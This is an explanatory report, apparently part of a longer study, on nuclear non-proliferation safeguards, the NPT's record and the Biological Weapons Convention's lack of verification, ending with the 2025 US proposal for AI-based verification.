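Inspectors still need to know where to look. They use satellite images, trade records and tips from national intelligence agencies, though the tips may be wrong or self-interested. States' own declarations also help, because a false one can conflict with other evidence. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building in 2007 that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* uses the case to show how a reporting requirement can catch a state that lies. But the building had already been bombed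 by then, so the contradiction only helped inspectors work out what it had been.

The same study finds no known major failure of safeguards where an Additional Protocol was in force, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there have been few known attempts to cheat under the stronger rules and an undetected violation would not be counted. The protocol is also voluntary, so it may attract states with little to hide, the same selection problem that von Stein found in the currency treaty.

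According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements at the end of 2024, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of these 137 states, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it drew that conclusion only for declared material, because it had not finished checking for secret activities. Its conclusion was also limited to declared material for 31 states without a protocol, where it lacked the wider access a protocol gives it to search for undeclared material and activities.

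## 1970 to 2026: how far nuclear weapons spread and what the treaty contributed

Kennedy forecast that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but by the end of the decade there were at most eight. That count includes India, which had carried out a single test, and South Africa, which had just finished its first device. Today there are nine. Bressler (2021) points out in *Has the nuclear nonproliferation treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons?* that dozens of countries have the money, scientists and industry to build a bomb, so lack of ability does not explain why there are so few nuclear powers.

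Most governments that considered building nuclear weapons never acquired them. Bleek's (2017) dataset, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, lists 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, ten of which acquired weapons they could deliver. One published summary of the paper gives 17 states that launched a programme and another gives 16, which shows how hard it is to classify secret projects.

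| State | First test or weapon | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Member from 1970, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Member from 1970, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Member from 1970, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Joined in 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | Joined in 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | about 1967, never confirmed | Never joined |
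| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | about 1979 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons |
| Pakistan | 1980s, tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | tested in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |

The table leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by 1996.

Six states got the bomb before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, roughly one every four years. Four have acquired it since, about one every 14 years, even though the technology has become easier to master. The treaty may explain this slowdown. Another possible explanation is that the remaining states wanted the bomb less, since the great powers had the strongest reasons to want it and got it first.

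The early treaty was also weak. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, and several had active weapons programmes. An article excerpted by Bunk, a website that collects writing on history, compares the treaty in those years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

### What the statistical studies found

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, reviews 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Bressler discusses their work in the second part of his essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, and gives two reasons why such studies are unreliable.

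One problem is the data, because governments hide when their weapons programmes start and end, and so few states have built nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of events can reverse a study's findings.

The other problem is that governments choose whether to join, as von Stein found with the currency treaty. Bressler describes three types of member. Some states never wanted the bomb and lose nothing by joining. Others want it but join under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hold them back. In the third type, one government joins and a later one regrets it but cannot leave without revealing its plans. The treaty constrains only the second and third types, and both have good reason to pretend to be the first.

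Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by matching. Their unit is the country-year, meaning one country in one year.

1. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its observable traits.
2. They paired country-years that looked very similar on this estimate and on other variables, except that one country was a member and the other was not.
3. They compared how often the members and the non-members in this matched sample pursued nuclear weapons.

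The estimated chance of pursuing weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is:

- members: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent
- non-members: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50 per cent

The years are not independent, because a government with no interest in the bomb this year will probably have none next year. Both ten-year figures are therefore probably too high, though the gap between members and non-members would remain. The yearly rates also cannot apply to the whole world. The treaty has about 185 members without nuclear weapons, so a rate of 1.14 per cent would mean about two of them pursuing the bomb for the first time every year, but Bleek's dataset has at most 17 programmes since the 1930s.

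Bressler's main objection is that matching can only use traits that researchers can measure. They cannot measure a government's desire for the bomb, and governments that want it try to hide this. Fuhrmann and Lupu respond with a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly a hidden trait would have to influence both joining the treaty and pursuing weapons to change the result. Bressler reports that this influence would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the effect.

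A simple example shows what "quite large" could mean. Suppose the treaty has no effect and states are either keen, pursuing the bomb in 10 per cent of years, or indifferent, pursuing it in 0.5 per cent. To produce the observed rates, 7 per cent of the members in the matched sample would have to be keen, against 65 per cent of the non-members, a ninefold difference remaining after the matching.

That would be a large error for a careful method, but it is possible. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty because they wanted to keep the option of building weapons, and as membership approached 190, few other non-members remained for comparison. A hidden trait could also make the true effect much smaller than the estimate without reversing it. Bressler concludes that the study is the most credible statistical answer so far, but that statistics may be unable to settle the question.

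Other biases could hide part of the treaty's effect. Exporters restrict sales to non-members too, so the treaty may also make the bomb harder to build for the states in the comparison group. Kaplow (2015) argues that institutions can matter even if they only screen their members, because other governments can infer what a state wants from its joining several of them. A country has less reason to build the bomb if it can see that its neighbour has no interest in one. A comparison between members and non-members would miss much of this benefit.

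The treaty may also have encouraged some proliferation, because it promises members help with civilian nuclear energy. Fuhrmann's earlier study, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), examined more than 2,000 agreements on such help signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help, even just training for scientists or a research reactor, were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually acquire them. Some of this link may run the other way, because a government that already wants the bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors. But India's first bomb had already shown that civilian help could contribute to a weapon.

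### Taiwan and South Korea

Individual cases can show who or what made a government stop, which averages cannot. Scholars who doubt the treaty's effect point to other explanations, such as threats and alliances. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014), for example, classifies each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its power relative to its enemies, and how well its allies protected it.

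Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but pursued the bomb anyway. China had tested its first weapon in 1964, and Taiwan's military began a secret programme a few years later. Taiwan bought a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that supplied the plutonium for India's test. IAEA inspections in the 1970s added to American suspicions, and the United States made Taiwan promise not to extract plutonium, but some work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. The United States then forced Taiwan to shut the reactor down.

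Taiwan gave in because it depended on the United States for defence and reactor fuel. The treaty did not prevent the weapons programme, but its inspections helped the Americans detect it and gave them a standard to cite.

South Korea started its programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. President Park Chung-hee's government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that this would endanger the two countries' security relationship and the financing of South Korea's power stations, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. It had ratified the NPT in April 1975, under pressure from foreign suppliers and while it still planned to buy the plant.

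In a dataset, South Korea appears as a state that joined the treaty and then gave up its programme, but American pressure helped cause both. Matching similar states would correct for this only if the researchers had a good measure of that pressure.

The Soviet Union also pressed its allies not to acquire nuclear weapons. Bressler describes a formal model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep the bomb from their own allies as well as from others. Non-proliferation serves the nuclear powers, according to SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, because it keeps their club exclusive and gives them more political influence over non-nuclear allies. But Bressler notes that collusion cannot be the full explanation, because Argentina, Brazil, France and China joined the treaty after the Cold War, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

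### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden is the clearest example of a government that chose to stop. It was neutral, had its own uranium and advanced industry, and studied building a bomb from 1945. By the 1960s the governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build one, and military leaders feared that a nuclear programme would take money from aircraft and conventional forces. They also assumed that the United States would probably help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden had largely abandoned the idea of a bomb by the time it signed the NPT in 1968.

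Sweden decided against the bomb before the treaty existed, but the treaty may still have influenced that decision, rather than merely screening for states that had already made it. Governments had been discussing such a treaty for years, and Swedish diplomats were among its leading supporters. The prospect of an agreement made it easier to postpone a decision on the bomb, and later gave its opponents a respectable alternative. Any such influence would be very hard to measure.

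Of the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, South Africa had gone furthest. Outside the treaty, it secretly built six bombs from highly enriched uranium, using its own ore and enrichment plant. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after taking office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers suspect he also wanted to keep the weapons from a future black-majority government.

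The treaty caused none of this, but it was useful afterwards. South Africa joined in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors checked the enrichment plant's production records against the uranium that remained and found no sign that the government had kept any bombs. Without that check, other countries would have had only de Klerk's word. Bressler considers such work an underrated part of the treaty's value and cites the dismantling of Libya's programme after 2003 as another example.

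### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, partly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused them access to two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years, until the United States accused it of a secret enrichment programme and the deal collapsed. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

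North Korea tested nuclear weapons only after it left the treaty, and optimists about the treaty count this as support for their claim that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under its safeguards. But North Korea ran its reactor and separated plutonium from the fuel while it was still a member, and in the 1990s American intelligence agencies thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The inspections did expose North Korea's false declaration, and the freeze probably delayed its arsenal by several years.

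North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty had few immediate consequences. Ford writes in an American foreign affairs journal that China kept the Security Council from responding until North Korea's first nuclear test three years later. Governments and officials have since proposed ways to deter withdrawals, including Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left. None of the proposals has become a rule, so another state could probably leave the same way.

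### Iran

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the Shah. The Islamic Republic stayed in the treaty after the 1979 revolution but hid much of its nuclear work for years. An exile group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and IAEA reports then described the programme in detail. The agency's Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its programme and accept closer inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent uranium-235, enough for power station fuel. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. The IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them only in 2019. By June 2025 it was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching to 60 per cent, which Al-Monitor's *US, Iran resume nuclear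 talks as Trump ratchets up war threats* (2026) calls a short technical step from weapons grade.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war that the United States joined. Iran later said the attacks had halted all its enrichment, according to PBS. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that the attacks destroyed one of Iran's three enrichment plants and badly damaged the other two.

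It is not clear that the attacks destroyed the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before the war it had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that more than 200 kg was in tunnels at Isfahan and some was at Natanz. Inspectors have not been able to check this.

Diplomacy failed again the following winter. Britain, France and Germany had restored UN sanctions in September 2025, using a procedure in the 2015 deal that no country could veto. In talks in February 2026, Iran offered to pause enrichment and later resume it only to make reactor fuel, under monitoring and without stockpiling enriched uranium gas. Unnamed American officials said Iran was not serious about a deal. On 28 February, two days after the third round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme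 leader, Ali Khamenei (Davenport 2026, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*). Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme but presented no evidence. A few days later, Grossi said that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons".

A ceasefire took effect in April, and in June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance said inspectors would return, perhaps the same day. Hours later, Iran's foreign ministry said Iran had made no new nuclear commitments (Al-Monitor, 2026). Both sides continued limited strikes into September.

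On 9 September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. Both can veto Council resolutions, so the report is unlikely to lead to new penalties there.

By late November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The four Western powers that pressed Iran on 19 November said no technical obstacle prevented access. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to the Iranian state media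 outlet Press TV (2026, *Iran's nuclear chief*).

Iran remains a member of the treaty but may withdraw. In September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand". These threats may be partly a bargaining tactic, since Iranian politicians have made them for years without acting on them.

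Iran's record is evidence both for and against the treaty. More than fifty years after joining, Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and for most of the past two decades other governments knew roughly how much uranium it had and where, because the treaty obliged Iran to admit inspectors. But the treaty let Iran enrich uranium, and neither it nor the 2015 deal stopped Iran from enriching to near weapons grade after the United States left the deal.

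Military force destroyed Iranian plants that diplomacy had only limited, but it also ended monitoring of the nuclear material that matters most. Other governments could conclude that North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, is safer than Iran, which stayed in and did not build one. It is still uncertain whether they will, and they might equally notice that Iran's enrichment programme brought it sanctions and two wars.

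### Warheads and the end of New START

The treaty did far less to limit the arsenals of the states that already had the bomb. The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and was roughly 12,000 in early 2026, a fall of more than 80 per cent. The United States and Russia hold nearly nine-tenths of today's warheads. More than 9,000 of the 12,000 are in military stockpiles, and most of the rest are retired but yet to be dismantled.

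Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War. Treaties between the two largest nuclear powers set limits and allowed each side to check the other's missiles, but none required either side to destroy its warheads. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Better relations probably caused both the cuts and the agreements, while the agreements made the cuts easier to trust and harder to reverse.

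The two countries signed the last of these treaties, New START, on 8 April 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the real number of warheads could be higher. The parties exchanged data and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

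New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries keep to its central limits for another year, but Trump declined and called for a wider agreement that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. China has at least 600 warheads and is adding to them quickly, but it has long refused limits while the United States and Russia have many times more. Those two countries could increase their deployed forces fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto missiles that now carry fewer than they can hold.

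It is unclear how much cutting existing arsenals affects the spread of weapons to new states. Scheinman (2021) describes an old dispute over whether progress on disarmament makes other governments more willing to renounce the bomb, as supporters of arms control tend to believe. The pattern since 1986 offers only limited support for this view, because North Korea built its arsenal during the steepest cuts in history. Its reasons had much more to do with the United States and South Korea than with the number of nuclear weapons worldwide.

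### The review conference of 2026

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. In May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft to a decision.

An important obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT review conference was a sentence in the draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Regional disputes had also prevented agreement at the two previous conferences. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free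 of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Viet was more pessimistic, calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

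When a review conference fails to agree on a final document, members' legal obligations don't change and inspections continue. Conferences also ended without agreement in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty gained members in the following decades. The deadlock is better evidence of poor relations among the members than of imminent proliferation. It would matter more if Iran withdrew, because the members would then have to agree on a response, which they failed to do over North Korea.

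## From 1969: the ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids biological weapons to every member and has no inspectors, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and relies on inspectors to check the other members. The United States accepted a ban when nobody could check compliance partly because it had decided to give up its own biological weapons before it negotiated the convention.

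### Why Nixon ended the American programme

The United States had run an offensive biological weapons programme since 1943. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare, even in retaliation, and limited American research to defensive work such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Many officials doubted that biological weapons had much military value. Infections take days to disable anyone, so they are of little use in battle, and the weapons' effects depend on the weather. An epidemic could also spread to the attacker's own side. Nixon warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He did not need germs to deter a germ attack either, because he had nuclear weapons, and he told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

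The other argument was that American research could help countries without nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, pointed out that American scientists were developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford, and had nothing to gain from a cheap alternative. Large American field trials in the 1960s had made the concern more pressing by suggesting that biological weapons could work over wide areas.

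The argument that the weapons are nearly useless and the argument that they are dangerous can both be right, because a weapon that adds little to a nuclear arsenal could add a great deal to the forces of a state without one.

Nixon also had political reasons. Critics were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. By renouncing biological weapons, Nixon could answer some of this criticism while keeping chemical ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive biological capability, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured ending the programme. The decision fits George Downs's argument that governments readily give up what they value little. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officers had disobeyed the president's orders and kept a small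 stock of toxins.

### What the convention forbids

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, because talks on banning them together with chemical weapons were making no progress. The Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them.

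Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with equipment for delivering them as weapons. It does not list forbidden germs, because whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may grow a deadly microbe to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and it may not keep far more of the microbe than the vaccine work could need.

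This wording has lasted well, whereas a list of banned agents drawn up in 1972 would have omitted everything biologists have learned to make since. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the convention, pointed to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not found in nature. Article I already covers such viruses if someone makes them for a hostile purpose. *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that the definition needs no revision, but calls the difficulty of proving malicious intent the treaty's critical weakness. Finding a dangerous microbe does not prove a violation without evidence of what it is for.

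The convention provides no inspectors to look for such evidence. A British draft would have let the UN investigate reports that someone had used biological weapons, but the American and Soviet governments left this out of the final text. American officials thought no one could verify the ban. They accepted it anyway because the United States had already given up the weapons and they did not expect a country that cheated to gain much.

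Since 1987 members have sent each other annual reports on matters such as their defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checks whether the reports are true. By early December 2025, 117 members had sent one that year, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). That was a record, but only about three-fifths of the membership.

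### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union had studied biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade its leaders that the country had fallen behind in genetics and that the new science could produce better weapons. The leaders expanded the programme just as Western biologists were agreeing to pause some gene-splicing experiments. In 1975 the Soviet government told other countries that it had no biological weapons. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise and did make some real medicines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people.

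The Soviet Union's reasons for cheating are uncertain. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief in the late 1960s and early 1970s by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, the deception made the renunciation less convincing to the government that the United States most needed to influence. But the Soviet Union may instead have seen the American withdrawal as a chance to get ahead, and the absence of inspections made cheating less risky.

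In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and the United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980, during the first conference to review the convention. The Soviet government kept to its explanation for more than a decade. In 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present the evidence for tainted meat, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found their account plausible.

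Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. These showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax rather than eaten it in bad meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

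Foreign governments suspected the cause of a deadly outbreak in a large city almost from the start, but settling it took 13 years. That depended on two doctors who disobeyed orders and on the collapse of the Soviet government, and the convention contributed little.

### Defectors and the trilateral visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme far larger than Western agencies had imagined. Britain and the United States complained privately to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, rather than to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and admitted nothing, but could not convincingly explain some of the equipment the experts saw. Alibek, who had helped to organise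 the concealment, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

Yeltsin promised to end the programme, and in September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their biological sites to one another. The visits began with non-military sites in Russia. Russian experts then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some linked to the drug company Pfizer, and afterwards accused the Americans of keeping an old plant ready for weapons production. The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s.

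Western inspectors have never entered Russia's three main military biological laboratories, including the site of the Sverdlovsk accident. The visits failed partly because each side could present ordinary equipment as suspicious. They probably also harmed later negotiations, because American drug companies concluded that inspectors would embarrass them and learn their secrets.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

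Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of a scarce material that comes from large plants. A biological programme gives them much less to work with:

- The material grows. A laboratory can destroy its entire stock before a visit and replace it afterwards from a tiny sample. The material balance that nuclear inspectors rely on would mean nothing.
- The facilities can be small. The Soviet programme was enormous because its leaders wanted enough weapons for a major war, but a state with more modest aims could use a few ordinary rooms. In 1999 and 2000 the Pentagon secretly built a small working plant from commercially available equipment, and made only harmless bacteria in it, to find out how easily a hostile state could do the same.
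- The equipment is dual-use, so finding it proves little. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some experts therefore think true verification may be impossible.

Even a legal laboratory can be the source of an attack. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence institute.

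Iraq's experience suggests that inspectors can sometimes overcome these difficulties. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN inspectors dismantling Iraq's weapons programmes found that the country had imported far more of one laboratory supply than its hospitals could have used. Iraqi officials could not account for the excess, and in July 1995 they admitted making biological weapons. As with Syria's purchases of barite, trade records revealed a deception that inspecting the buildings might have missed. But these inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and they still needed four years to get the admission. They learned that Iraq had filled bombs and missiles with biological agents only after one of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law defected in August.

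Dual-use equipment can also lead to false accusations. In 2003 the United States justified its invasion of Iraq partly by claiming that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which turned out not to exist.

### The draft protocol of 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi cases persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspections. In 1995 negotiators began work on a supplementary treaty, called a protocol. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories each year. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random, asked for clarification when a declaration looked odd, and investigated specific accusations at short notice.

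In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no amendments could fix it. The American government had three main objections. It believed that inspectors would miss real violations, because a cheating state would not declare the site or would clean it before a visit. It also feared that inspectors would learn valuable secrets from drug and biotechnology companies, and that declarations would show enemies which diseases American soldiers could not resist.

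A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows the force of the first objection. Suppose a country declares 200 sites, hides a weapons programme in one of them, and receives five random visits a year. The chance that inspectors visit the right site in a given year is 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. If they recognise the programme half the time, the chance of catching it at least once in ten years is:

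1 − (1 − 0.025 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

If the programme is at an undeclared site, random visits will never find it.

Supporters of the protocol replied that random visits did not have to catch cheaters on their own. Declarations would give intelligence agencies specific claims to check against other evidence, and short-notice investigations could follow up tips about undeclared sites. A government would also have to hide its programme from the honest officials who filled in its declarations. Supporters answered worries about company secrets by pointing out that chemical firms already admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a host cover up equipment or restrict samples as long as it answers the inspectors' concerns some other way. They also complained that the United States was rejecting the draft as weak after its own negotiators had helped weaken it by insisting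 on limits to the visits.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. The protocol probably would not have exposed a careful violator by itself, but nuclear safeguards had also failed to find Iraq's secret enrichment plants, and governments improved those safeguards afterwards. The worry about secrets was more serious in biology than in nuclear power, since a company's most valuable property may be a microbe that fits in a test tube. Any inspection regime requires giving up some secrecy so that inspectors can have access, and in 2001 the American government thought the protocol required giving up too much.

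Export controls were also an obstacle, because several countries, including Iran and China, wanted the protocol to weaken them and Western governments refused. But the American rejection ended the talks. On the final day of the review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed abolishing the negotiators' mandate, and the other members could only suspend the meeting for a year.

### Negotiations in 2025 and 2026

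Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, and its main proposals are a body to advise on new science and another to help poorer members with peaceful biology. For verification, it proposes only a second working group. According to CBW Events, this second group would meet for about 20 days a year and might consider legally binding measures, and negotiations could follow the review conference after next. That conference is due in 2032, so inspections are unlikely before the mid-2030s even if every stage succeeds.

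Every decision requires consensus, and Russia and Iran have repeatedly withheld their agreement. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan to adopt the two new bodies early. A year later the working group missed its target for finishing, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after a day. In February 2026 the group made "modest progress", according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

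The oldest dispute is over exports. The convention promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment for peaceful purposes, much as the NPT does for nuclear technology. Some countries say that sanctions and refused export licences break this promise. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that others insist on their right to block sales that could contribute to a weapon. Separately, in August 2026, US delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

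By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text. The figure overstates their progress, because the most disputed passages remain and no part binds anyone until members adopt the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie himself suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, because investigations of alleged use would fall within its scope.

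The final session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt their report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He reminded them that the convention still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

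### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The idea, which Russia called "brilliant", surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for 24 years.

Trump did not explain how the system would work, and his government published no plan. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, Jean Pascal Zanders reports a rumour among diplomats that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the speech's drafting. That would explain the missing details, but nobody has confirmed the rumour.

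The United States submitted no paper to the working group in December 2025. It held a lunchtime event for delegates instead. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who accused China of a secret nuclear test two months later. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench notes that he returned to verification only at the end of his speech, without connecting it to AI, and that the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system.

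Some of these uses are sensible. Software that compares trade records, publications and satellite images might have revealed Iraq's strange purchases sooner. But such software can only analyse the information it is given, and the convention gives nobody the right to collect more. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to. Trust is another difficulty. CBW Events asks whether governments would let a shared system train on secret intelligence that might leak, and whether they would accept an accusation from a system whose reasoning they could not follow. A government accused by an American-built system would have an obvious reason to reject the result.

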